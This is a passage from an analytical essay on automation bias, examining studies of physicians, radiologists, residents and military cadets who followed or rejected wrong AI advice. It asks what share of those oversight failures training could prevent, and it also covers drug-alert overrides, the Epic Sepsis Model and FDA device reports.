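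Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. The trial's preregistration, *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), lists the scoring criteria: plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the choice of top diagnosis, and sensible next steps.

Physicians with sound advice scored an average of 84.9 percent, and those with partly wrong advice scored 73.3 percent, a gap of 11.6 points, or 14.0 after statistical adjustment. On the top diagnosis alone, the averages were 90.5 and 76.1 percent, with an adjusted gap of 18.3 points. A reasonable second-best answer earned half marks, so these averages are not the percentage of patients diagnosed correctly. Gaps of this size are very unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 44 participants.

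These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the cases in the flawed-advice group had sound recommendations. If both groups did equally well on those, the 14-point gap comes entirely from the other three cases, and the gap on those cases must have been about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so many physicians in the flawed-advice group never saw the errors. If the flawed advice made no difference to them, those who did consult ChatGPT scored about 40 points lower per flawed case. Both estimates are rough, but they suggest that a physician who read a wrong recommendation often did badly on that patient.

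### The missing untrained group

Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so the 14 points are harm that remained after training. Twenty hours of AI literacy training therefore does not make physicians immune to a model's errors. But the trial can't show how much of the failure is due to inadequate training, because nobody knows how many points untrained physicians would have lost on the same cases. If they would have lost 21, the course prevented a third of the harm. If they would have lost 14, it prevented none, and if they would have lost only 10, it increased the harm. The published figures are compatible with all three.

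A result like this does not prove that training doesn't work, just as injuries among people wearing seat belts don't prove that seat belts don't work. The trial also provides no evidence that the physicians would have done worse without the course.

The trial also had no group working without AI, so the 14-point gap is hard to interpret even as a measure of automation bias. A physician who spotted every planted error, ignored the AI's recommendation and worked out the diagnosis alone would have shown no automation bias, but might still have scored lower than a colleague who had good advice. Some of the gap therefore comes from losing useful help, and only the rest comes from following bad advice.

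A simulation study in Spain shows how much a baseline can matter. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family physicians conducted 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant produced a diagnosis in every consultation, but the physicians saw it in only about half. They were prepared with a 30-minute orientation to the simulation, not a course in AI.

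When the assistant was wrong and its suggestion was visible, the physicians' first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9 percent). When the assistant was wrong but its suggestion was hidden, their diagnosis still matched it in 19 of 47 (40.4 percent), so physicians and the assistant evidently made many of the same errors independently. About 20 of the 29 errors made with the suggestion visible would therefore probably have happened without it, and attributing all 29 to the AI would overstate its effect. The difference between the two conditions was not statistically significant, so the study does not establish how much the assistant misled physicians.

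### Trained physicians with and without a model

The Lahore researchers had already run a companion trial that did include physicians working without AI. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 60 physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose up to six cases between December 2024 and May 2025. According to LUMS, they had also taken 20 hours of training, which covered how to recognise AI errors. Half could use GPT-4o alongside conventional resources. The others could use the medical database PubMed, Google without its AI summaries, or any other resource except language models.

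Among the 58 participants who finished, those with the model scored an average of 71.4 percent, compared with 42.6 percent for those without it. The adjusted difference was 27.5 percentage points. Both groups took about ten minutes per case.

The trial's abstract presents this very large gain as evidence of a critical need for AI education. The trial did not test that need, though it may be real. Both groups had taken the course, so the course cannot explain the difference between them. The trial measured the effect of giving a model to physicians who already know how to use one, which combines access and training. Untrained physicians might have gained just as much from the same model, or hardly anything.

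*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier American trial, tested access to GPT-4 without a course like the one in Lahore. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those with conventional resources scored 74 percent, which is not a significant difference. The gap of about 25 points between this gain and the 27.5-point gain in Lahore does not necessarily measure the effect of training, because the two gains come from separate trials.

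But the two trials differed in more than training. The American physicians scored 74 percent without the model, so they had less room to improve than the Pakistani physicians, who scored 42.6 percent. The Lahore trial also used a newer model. The Lahore course may still account for some of the difference, but comparing two separate trials cannot show how much.

In the companion trial, GPT-4o working alone also scored 11.5 points higher than the trained physicians who could consult it. So on average, the physicians lost more by missing the model's good answers than they gained by correcting its bad ones. They may have rejected sound advice, or asked the wrong questions and never received it. But LUMS reports that physicians did better than the model in 31 percent of cases. Qazi said these involved warning signs and contextual factors that the AI seemed to have missed. Telling the physicians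 to trust the model more might have raised their average score but made them do worse in some of those cases.

If the planted errors account for the whole raw gap in the Lahore trial of flawed advice, physicians there averaged about 62 percent on the cases with errors, well above the 42.6 percent that physicians without a model scored in the companion Lahore trial. This doesn't show that wrong advice is better than none, because the cases may have differed in difficulty. It is possible, though, because the score covered more than the final diagnosis, and a recommendation with the wrong conclusion can still contain useful findings and tests to order.

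### Courses that taught everyone

Other recent studies of AI teaching in medicine have the same gap. The largest, *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners* (2026), followed 326 physicians from 39 countries through a 1.5-hour online course that told them to evaluate the AI's output and reasoning carefully instead of just accepting it. Their average score rose from 56.9 percent on a multiple-choice test before the course to 77.6 percent on a similar test afterwards.

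The physicians could use ChatGPT only in the second test. The 20.7-point gain therefore combines the effects of the course, access to ChatGPT, and anything they learned from taking the first test. Half of the physicians took the two sets of questions in the opposite order, so an easier second test does not explain the gain. The researchers decided against an untrained control group because participants had joined for the course and might have dropped out if assigned to go without it. Even with the course on offer, only 326 of 1,665 eligible physicians finished the study.

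The study also did not measure how physicians handled wrong advice. After the course, they reported more confidence in AI's accuracy and more willingness to use it. That may be justified, since ChatGPT probably helped them with the test. But more confidence in the AI gives a reviewer, if anything, less reason to check it.

Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) ran a closer test of oversight in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*. They gave second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, followed by a practice case. The students ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted an AI chatbot and ranked them again. Of 185 students, 65 became more accurate after using the chatbot, 26 became less accurate and 94 showed no change in accuracy.

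So the chatbot reduced accuracy for more than one in four of the students whose accuracy changed, soon after a lecture on its limitations. Students whose accuracy rose or fell both rated the AI as more influential than those whose accuracy stayed the same. They noticed the chatbot's influence but apparently could not tell whether it had helped or hurt their accuracy. All 185 students were meant to hear the lecture, and the study describes no untrained group. The lecture could therefore have kept the number whose accuracy fell from being much higher than 26, or it could have made no difference.

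Waldock, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful*, asked final-year students to judge ten answers from GPT-3.5, five of them wrong, and to name the earlier teaching that had helped. The replies may be useful for planning a curriculum, but they cannot show that the teaching worked. Students may not know where their judgement came from, and the researchers did not assign any students to go without a particular course.

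Randomized trials with medical students have usually varied the AI, not the teaching. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, gave 111 students correct AI explanations, misleading ones or none. The misleading explanations reduced accuracy, and the correct ones did not significantly improve it. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students worked with or without a language model. Their top diagnoses were correct 77.5 percent of the time with the model and 32.4 percent without it. Neither trial compared students who had learned about AI with students who had not.

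| Study | Participants | Who had AI teaching | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lahore, flawed advice | 44 physicians | Everyone, 20 hours | Sound advice and partly wrong advice |
| Lahore, companion trial | 60 physicians | Everyone, 20 hours | Model and no model |
| Online course | 326 physicians | Everyone, 1.5 hours | Before the course without AI, after it with AI |
| Hayden and colleagues | 185 students | Everyone, one lecture | Before and after consulting a chatbot |

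No published trial seems to have randomly assigned clinicians or medical students to AI training or none and then measured how they handled wrong advice. Puppart and Aru did this with high school students and found no significant benefit, but their training text was far shorter than the Lahore course and their participants were solving puzzles. Twenty hours of training might do much more for a physician.

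### A trial that would measure the training share

To run the missing trial, researchers would recruit physicians who had never taken an AI course, which should be easy, since 308 of the 326 in the online study had no previous training. They would randomly assign half to the 20-hour AI course and half to an equally long course on an unrelated subject. Everyone would then diagnose some cases with correct AI advice and others with incorrect advice. The untrained half could take the AI course after the trial, which would reduce the dropout risk that worried the online study's researchers.

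Participants described as "untrained" could still have experience with AI. In the rheumatology trial, 65 of the 68 students had used language models before. This prior experience is not a problem, because a hospital deciding whether to buy a course needs to know what the course adds to the experience its staff already have.

The researchers should count the failures on wrong-advice cases in each group and report separately how often each group rejected advice that was right. Checking only whether training narrowed the gap between right-advice and wrong-advice scores can mislead, because a course that taught physicians to get more out of good advice, but didn't change how they handled bad advice, would widen the gap and look harmful.

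Some cases should come with no advice, for the reason the Spanish study illustrates. In a hypothetical trial, untrained physicians give the planted wrong diagnosis in 50 percent of wrong-advice cases and trained physicians in 40 percent, so the training share is 20 percent. But if both groups would make the same mistake in 20 percent of those cases without advice, the advice causes errors in only 30 percent of cases for untrained physicians and 20 percent for trained ones. Training has then prevented a third of the errors that the AI caused. Each case would have to appear with right, wrong and no advice for different physicians, so that the hardest cases were not all in one condition.

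Another way to get a baseline is to ask physicians for a diagnosis before showing them the AI's advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) used this method to measure two abilities separately in 46 physicians. When a physician's first answer was wrong and the model's was right, they adopted the right answer 64.3 percent of the time. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, they resisted the wrong answer 64.6 percent of the time. A course that only made physicians suspicious of AI would raise the second figure and lower the first. However, committing to an answer first may itself make people more careful, and on the job they often see the AI's answer before forming their own.

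The wrong advice would also have to resemble what physicians see at work. In the same study, physicians resisted 92 percent of wrong answers that came without a supporting citation, but only 35 percent of those that came with one. If a trial planted errors without citations, both groups could resist most of them, leaving little room for the course to improve the results.

Such a trial would need far more people than the Lahore trials had. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 50 to 40 percent, researchers would need about 385 wrong-advice cases in each group. At three such cases per physician, that is roughly 260 physicians in all, about six times as many as in the flawed-advice trial. They would need somewhat more if the same physicians tend to fail repeatedly. Making errors as rare as they are in practice would also take more of each physician's time. If one recommendation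 in ten were wrong, each physician would need to work through 30 cases to see three errors, which would take five hours at ten minutes a case.

The physicians would then have to take a second test with new cases, perhaps six months later. Some should take only this later test, because the first test also trains them. In the Berlin experiment on missed alarms, the untrained students caught up after a single failure of the aid, and untrained physicians might do the same if they found out which recommendations had been wrong. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* describes a study of 372 medical students over 12 months of clinical rotations, which shows that a long follow-up is feasible. But that study measured AI literacy by asking the students about it, and the retest would have to use seeded errors again.

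A course in which the model fails on purpose would also be worth trying, since exposure to errors worked better than warnings in Berlin. Physicians may need someone to point out the failures. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had physicians treat fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly labeled as either highly or barely sensitive to a medicine. All the patients responded equally to the treatment, but the physicians struggled to learn this from the results, which contradicted the AI.

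Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure only the value of one course under one set of conditions. In a 2026 trial, on-screen accuracy cues raised the scores of 72 AI-trained physicians by 7.6 points when half of the AI's recommendations were wrong, so the share of oversight failures that training can prevent may well depend on what the screen already shows.

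## Comparisons of trained or experienced reviewers with untrained ones

Without a randomized trial of AI training for clinicians, people often compare existing groups, such as senior and junior radiologists, or officer cadets and civilians. The better-prepared group usually follows fewer of the AI's mistakes, but the groups also differ in ways other than training, and those differences could account for some or all of the gap.

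### Senior and junior radiologists

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a category from the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The suggestions were all correct for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

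Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestions were correct and 19.8 percent when they were wrong, a drop of 59.9 percentage points. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent, a drop of 36.8 points. If experience accounts for the whole difference between the two drops, it reduced the loss by 23.1 points, or 39 percent.

Experience made a difference of less than 3 points when the AI's suggestions were right. A hospital with a good AI system might therefore see little difference between its beginners and its experienced staff until the system made a mistake.

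Moderately experienced readers fell from 81.3 to 24.8 percent, a loss only 6 percent smaller than the beginners'. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* reports that the three groups had read mammograms for an average of 5, 13 and 129.6 months. Eight extra months of experience was associated with almost no protection, but roughly another decade was associated with a good deal. If short courses work the way experience does, they may offer little protection, though a course that targets the AI's errors might work faster.

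The estimate for very experienced readers is uncertain because only five of the 27 readers were in that group, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, also cautions against generalizing from an experiment with a simulated AI and such a high error rate. Nobody read the mammograms without AI suggestions. Beginners may depend more on good advice, and part of their larger drop in accuracy would then come from not getting it.

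In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, once with AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. In half of the scans, the AI had marked at least one harmless vessel as an aneurysm.

Without AI, the inexperienced readers were certain that there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings of these harmless vessels. When they saw the AI's false marks, they were certain in only 7. The moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and the very experienced ones stayed at 19. The three groups had rated the vessels similarly without AI, so the inexperienced readers' problem was apparently more that they deferred to the AI's marks than that they could not recognise a harmless vessel.

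It was reasonable for the beginners to defer to the AI, because they found 69 percent of the real aneurysms alone and all of them with its help. The veterans had much less to gain. With three readers in each group, though, one unusually stubborn veteran could have changed the result. Two of the radiologists also said the legal risk would make them feel compelled to follow up an AI finding they doubted, a pressure that neither experience nor a course would remove.

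*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) comes closest of these comparisons to isolating the effect of one part of training. The researchers gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 fictitious breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Half of the residents had completed a rotation in breast imaging. For each case, the researchers randomly assigned residents to see either the correct estimate or a wrong one.

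Residents without the rotation chose the right next step in 77.3 percent of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3 percent when it was wrong, a loss of 32.0 points. For residents with the rotation, the figures were 90.7 and 89.3 percent, a loss of 1.4 points, which is 96 percent smaller.

But the residents who had done the rotation were all in their fourth or fifth year, and the others were all in their first three, so either the rotation or the extra years may have taught them to resist wrong estimates. The wrong estimates also differed from the correct ones by at least 33 percentage points, which made them fairly easy to spot for anyone who understood the description. Residents who have to find the problem in an image don't get a description like that.

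*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) also found that qualified staff did better than students. Wrong AI feedback on X-rays of arms and hands reduced accuracy by 9.6 percent among 54 student radiographers and by 4.3 percent among 40 qualified ones. The qualified radiographers also trusted the AI less, which was reasonable because it was right about only 12 of the 21 examinations.

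### Experience and good advice

A much larger study, *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024), analysed how 140 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI. The AI improved some radiologists' readings and worsened others', and years of experience, a specialty in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict who would benefit.

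This conflicts with the mammogram result less than it seems to. Yu and colleagues measured the combined effect of the AI's good and bad advice, so a veteran who resists more bad advice but also ignores more good advice could show the same net effect as a beginner. They also divided the radiologists at six years of experience, so many in the less experienced group had probably been reading X-rays for far longer than Dratsch's beginners had been reading mammograms.

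Some evidence suggests that experts ignore good advice. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* tested doctors on Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In 16 percent of cases, the examiners disregarded a correct AI suggestion and reached a wrong diagnosis. Non-experts were more likely than experts to correct a wrong first answer after seeing a correct suggestion. Oddly, experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a right first answer even though the AI agreed with it. Both differences were only just statistically significant. If a hospital puts its most senior people in charge of checking AI, they may accept fewer wrong suggestions but reject more correct ones.

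### Cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university. Participants had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 10 seconds, and later 7, to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then received advice that was randomly right or wrong, from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

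In the easier rounds with AI advice, where the picture alone was enough to answer, the public switched to a wrong answer from the AI 9.0 percent of the time. The cadets did so 3.9 percent of the time, a rate 57 percent lower. Both rates are low partly because they include rounds in which the AI was right. In rounds with wrong advice, the statistically adjusted rates were 18.2 percent for the public and 8.3 percent for the cadets, a rate 54 percent lower.

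Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI caused the difference, though they say they cannot prove it. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and the cadets scored 0.53 on a short test of AI knowledge, compared with 0.27 for the public.

But the cadets were also much better at identifying aircraft. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 percent, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. If that explains why the two groups responded differently to advice, the cadets' advantage came from their skill at the task, and a course about AI would not give other people the same advantage.

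The cadets still followed wrong advice less often after statistical adjustment for practice scores, so skill may not fully explain the difference. However, five practice rounds with two possible answers each give only a crude measure of skill, so adjusting for the scores removes only part of skill's influence.

The coding even works against the cadets in one respect. Automation bias meant switching from a right answer to a wrong one on the basis of wrong advice, so only participants whose first answer was right could show it. If first answers were right as often as in the practice rounds, the public could have shown it in 52 of every 100 rounds with wrong advice and the cadets in 77. On that rough assumption, the public gave up a right answer about 35 percent of the time and the cadets about 11 percent. But many of the public's right answers must have been lucky guesses, which people give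 up easily.

In the same analysis, participants with more knowledge and experience of AI were no less likely to follow wrong advice once the researchers controlled for who was a cadet. This counts against AI education as the explanation, because if it had protected the cadets, it should have protected well-informed civilians too. General military training might still have helped the cadets, and so might whatever led them to apply to West Point and get in.

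Other differences between the two groups make it even harder to credit training. The cadets were at an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries, and the analysis did not adjust for country. Women made up 28 percent of the cadets and 57 percent of the public, though the analysis did adjust for sex. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, when far more people had used a chatbot and seen it make mistakes.

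Kahn and colleagues defend the three-year gap by arguing that recognising aircraft doesn't depend on technology and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. The first point is right, but the experiment was about how people treat an AI's advice. The second is doubtful for university-educated people under 26, who are among the most likely to have started using chatbots. Finally, they argue that the most important difference between the groups is the cadets' training, but the comparison was supposed to test whether that is true.

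### Did the cadets judge better or just switch less?

The cadets showed less automation bias than the public but rejected correct advice about as often, in 44.4 percent of rounds compared with 45.1 percent. Kahn and colleagues concluded that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make them more willing to take good advice.

The coding can't support that conclusion. Participants counted as following advice only if they changed their answer, so those who started with the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed were apparently recorded as rejecting correct advice. If the AI was right in about half of the rounds, this method counts roughly nine in ten of the AI's correct recommendations as rejected in both groups. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

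The cadets may have been better at telling right advice from wrong, or they may only have been less willing to switch. Overall, they changed their answers in 6.5 percent of rounds, compared with 11.6 percent for the public, and a general reluctance to switch would have reduced their automation bias by itself.

Cadets switched more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 percent of rounds) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6 percent), so their reluctance was not just stubbornness. The public hardly distinguished between the two descriptions. Attention to testing is a good habit for an officer, but it could not help in this experiment because the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right.

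### A little knowledge of AI

The 702 civilians came from a survey of 9,000 adults. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used the survey to study how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it. Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's AI background by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the lowest scores had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25 percent as scores increased, then fell to 16 percent at the top of the scale.

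Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. On their reading, complete novices distrust AI, people with some knowledge rely on it too much, and people with a lot rely on it about as much as they should. If they are right, a short course could do harm by moving people from the first group into the second. The physicians who took a 1.5-hour online course and became more confident in AI's accuracy would fit that pattern.

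The rise is better supported than the fall. Three-quarters of the respondents scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and nobody scored above 0.86. The published coefficients give 16 percent only for a score of 1. At 0.86 they give about 19 percent, nearly the same as for people with no background. Only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both knowledge questions fully correctly, so the survey provides very little evidence about real experts.

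Horowitz and Kahn counted every change of answer after AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, so their measure of switching also doesn't isolate over-reliance. People with some background in AI may have followed more bad advice, more good advice or both. Nobody assigned them that background, and people who like new technology may be more inclined both to read about AI and to accept its advice. Teaching a sceptic the same facts might not have the same effect.

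### Experts with a reason to care

Motivation could also explain why experts do better. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) examined why some studies of AI systems that explain their recommendations find automation bias and others do not. Many of the studies that found it had recruited online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly. Their tasks, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend, were ones in which they had no stake. Three studies gave experts a task from their own jobs and found much weaker evidence of automation bias. All four studies that found little or none also gave experts realistic tasks.

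Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the automation bias in the other studies came from people who had no incentive to check. Two of those studies support this, because they found automation bias even though their participants had relevant expertise. The participants, such as medical students, were given tasks that did not match their work.

However, these are only a handful of studies, and their tasks also differed in difficulty. Several of those that found automation bias asked people to predict the future, which is harder than checking something already in front of them. Dratsch's radiologists were experts doing something very close to their normal work, and wrong suggestions still lowered the scores of even the most experienced by 36.8 points. But they knew that no patient would suffer. Radiologists may check more carefully when a patient is waiting for the result, and an experiment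 with old mammograms would miss that effect.

### Why the gap is not the training share

The comparisons can be put on a common footing by calculating how much smaller the better-prepared group's loss or error rate was.

| Study | Groups | Measure | Less prepared | Better prepared | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Inexperienced and very experienced radiologists | Accuracy lost to wrong advice | 59.9 points | 36.8 points | 39% |
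| Kahn and colleagues | Civilians and cadets | Wrong advice followed | 18.2% | 8.3% | 54% |
| Rainey and colleagues | Student and qualified radiographers | Accuracy lost to wrong advice | 9.6% | 4.3% | 55% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Junior and senior residents | Accuracy lost to wrong advice | 32.0 points | 1.4 points | 96% |
| Kim and colleagues | Inexperienced and very experienced radiologists | Certainty lost on harmless vessels | 40.0 points | 0 points | 100% |

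The two groups in each study differed in more than training, and most of the other differences favour the better-prepared group. None of the reductions can therefore be read as the share of failure due to training, even on that study's own measure.

Selection alone can produce a gap of this size. Suppose careful people follow wrong advice 5 percent of the time and careless people 25 percent, and training changes neither rate. If 35 percent of civilians and 85 percent of cadets are careful, civilians will follow wrong advice 18 percent of the time and cadets 8 percent. Those are almost exactly the rates Kahn and colleagues found, even though training accounts for none of the gap in this example.

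Selection continues after people are hired. Radiologists who find the work too hard may leave it, so those who remain after ten years were probably better than average at the start. Comparing them with beginners would therefore overstate the effect of experience. Seniority also changes incentives, since a consultant who signs the report has more to lose from an error than a resident whose work someone else will check.

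Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, but nobody in these studies measured carefulness. Adjustment also fails when two differences always occur together. In the residents' study, every fourth-year resident had done the rotation and no third-year resident had, so no statistical method could separate the effect of the rotation from that of seniority.

Confounding can also hide a benefit. A hospital might give its AI course to the staff who handle the hardest cases, and they would then miss more errors than untrained colleagues with easy ones. Long use of an AI system may also erode the skills that help experienced reviewers catch errors, so their performance can reflect both gains from experience and losses from relying on the system.

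Comparing the same people before and after training avoids many of these problems but introduces another. Suppose every reviewer in a hospital misses five of ten seeded errors on average. On any one test, some will miss seven or more through bad luck. If the hospital sends those people to a useless course and tests them again, they will miss about five, and the course will appear to have prevented at least 29 percent of their misses.

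Yu and colleagues showed this effect in their chest X-ray data. Weaker radiologists seemed to benefit far more from AI when the researchers used the same cases to measure both unaided performance and benefit from AI, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant when they used separate cases for the two measurements.

### What natural experiments could add

In a natural experiment, who gets trained depends on something unrelated to the reviewers' ability or motivation. This happens fairly often in hospitals and armies, usually because of scheduling.

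A residency programme could allow a comparison of trained and untrained reviewers. If the timetable sends half of the third-year residents to breast imaging in the autumn and the other half in the spring, researchers could test everyone in January with the same correct and incorrect AI advice. Both halves would have the same seniority and, if the residents had no say in the timetable, similar ability. The difference in their results would measure the effect of the rotation, though the rotation teaches breast imaging, not the use of AI.

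When an AI course reaches some hospitals before others, researchers can compare how the miss rate changes in the two groups. Suppose it falls from 60 percent to 40 in the hospitals that get the course first, and from 60 to 52 in those still waiting, perhaps because everyone is getting used to the software. The trained hospitals would probably have reached 52 percent without the course, so the training share is (52 − 40) / 52, or 23 percent. A simple before-and-after comparison would give 33 percent. This method works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate, which researchers can partly check by looking at earlier months.

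A test with a pass mark offers a third opportunity. If reviewers who score below 70 must take a refresher course, those who scored 69 and 71 are nearly alike, but only those who scored 69 get the training. The comparison would reveal little about the weakest reviewers, who might gain the most or the least from a course.

For West Point, the simplest improvement would be to test cadets on arrival and again at graduation. If new cadets already followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians of the same age and nationality tested in the same month, selection would be the better explanation. If the gap developed during their four years there, something at the academy would have caused it. Finding out whether the cause was the teaching about AI would require a further comparison, for instance between cadets who took an optional AI course and those who applied but lost a lottery for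 places.

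## Records of clinical decision support in use

Hospitals and regulators keep records of ordinary work, where time is short and mistakes can injure someone. These include logs of alerts that doctors dismissed, reports of accidents with devices, and statistics on how many growths or cancers doctors found. The records are more realistic than experiments, but they almost never show which reviewers had been trained.

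### Doctors who dismiss drug alerts

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of how doctors respond to alerts from prescribing software. Average override rates ranged from 46.2 to 96.2 percent.

Overriding a warning about two medicines is the right decision if the patient has taken them together for years without trouble. In many of the studies, pharmacists or doctors therefore checked a sample of overrides against guidelines and the patient's chart. They judged most overrides of allergy alerts appropriate, but for drug interaction alerts the proportion ranged from none to more than 80 percent.

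An inappropriate override is a case of under-reliance, and it can harm patients. Five of the 23 studies examined patient outcomes after inappropriate overrides, and all five found more adverse drug events.

The failure rate depends heavily on the kind of alert. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 drug-interaction alerts in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. Doctors accepted 40 percent of them, and 68.2 percent of 496 sampled overrides were appropriate. The other overrides put patients at risk of sharp falls in blood pressure, heart damage and other conditions. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* examined 4,120 alerts about medicines that can be unsafe for people with weak kidneys. Prescribers overrode 78.2 percent of them, and only 29.4 percent of 289 sampled overrides were appropriate.

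If those samples were typical, prescribers wrongly dismissed about 19 of every 100 interaction alerts and 55 of every 100 kidney alerts. The first figure may be too high because its sample came from the 62 doctors who overrode alerts most often.

The usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which people who see many useless warnings stop reading them. The kidney study gives this some support. The 40 prescribers who triggered more than 20 kidney alerts overrode 90.5 percent of them, while the rest overrode an average of 70 percent. But those 40 prescribers may have repeatedly seen the same alert for patients whose treatment they had already thought through.

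Fatigue is also unlikely to explain all of these overrides. Over three years, the 1,718 prescribers in that system triggered 197,288 medication alerts of all kinds, an average of less than one a week each. Some prescribers must have seen far more, but the typical one hardly saw enough to be worn out by them. Prescribers may have made some of these overrides because they were in a hurry or didn't know how a medicine behaves in someone with weak kidneys, and training could correct only the lack of knowledge.

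Some of the reasons doctors gave for overriding alerts point to poor data, such as an out-of-date medicine list, an incorrect allergy record, or a missing body weight that a dose alert depended on. The most common reasons were "will monitor" and that the patient had tolerated the medicine before. Doctors may have chosen those after careful judgement or because they were the quickest way to close the window.

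Poly and colleagues did not record whether prescribers had been trained, so their review cannot show what share of failures was due to training. The evidence on reducing the number of alerts is only slightly better. The Harvard-affiliated practices had removed many unimportant interaction warnings, and their doctors accepted 40 percent of the rest. In several other studies in the review, doctors accepted fewer than 10 percent of interaction alerts. Removing unimportant warnings may explain the difference, but the sites also differed in their patients, software and staff.

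Rates can differ just as much within one study. In one study from the review, Ahn and colleagues found that doctors overrode 94 percent of interaction alerts in the emergency department and 57 percent on general wards. Emergency doctors have less time to read alerts, but they may also prescribe more single doses, for which interactions often matter less.

Alert logs can be inaccurate or incomplete. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* found that many physicians changed an order after an alert and then re-entered the original prescription. A simple log would count those alerts as accepted. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, set in a Korean emergency department, could not assess whether overrides were appropriate because the database recorded neither their reasons nor their results. *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision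 support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* (Bell, Garfield and colleagues, 2018) used direct observation instead of logs on three English cardiology wards. Prescribers overrode 69 percent of 199 alerts, though people may read alerts more carefully when watched.

### An alert that was usually wrong

Sometimes alerts are so poor that ignoring them is sensible. Hundreds of American hospitals installed the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone had evaluated it independently. The model warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sánchez describes a later evaluation of 38,455 hospitalizations, in which the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88 percent of its alerts were false.

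A doctor who dismissed all of those alerts unread would have been right 88 percent of the time. A high rate of appropriate overrides may therefore mean only that the software is usually wrong, and it doesn't prove that reviewers are checking the alerts.

Training could help a doctor recognise sepsis when the model doesn't raise an alert, but it could not have revealed the model's error rate, because a doctor sees only one patient at a time. The hospitals could have measured that rate by testing the model on their own past patients before switching it on.

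### Accidents reported to the regulator

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. Manufacturers must report a malfunction that could cause death or serious injury if it happened again, even if it hurt nobody.

Between January 2015 and October 2021, the FDA received 266 reports about 25 devices that researchers could confirm used machine learning. Of these, 248 (93 percent) described problems with the device and 18 (7 percent) problems with how someone used it. Patients were harmed in 33 of the device problems (13 percent) and 10 of the use problems (56 percent), so a reported use problem was about four times as likely to involve harm.

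These reports don't show that only 7 percent of failures are human, because one model of mammography machine accounts for 184 of the reports, many of them about mechanical faults such as an arm that moved by itself. Without that machine, use problems make up as much as 22 percent of the remaining reports. The difference in harm is also hard to interpret, because manufacturers have to report dangerous malfunctions that hurt nobody, whereas a user's mistake may come to light only because someone was hurt.

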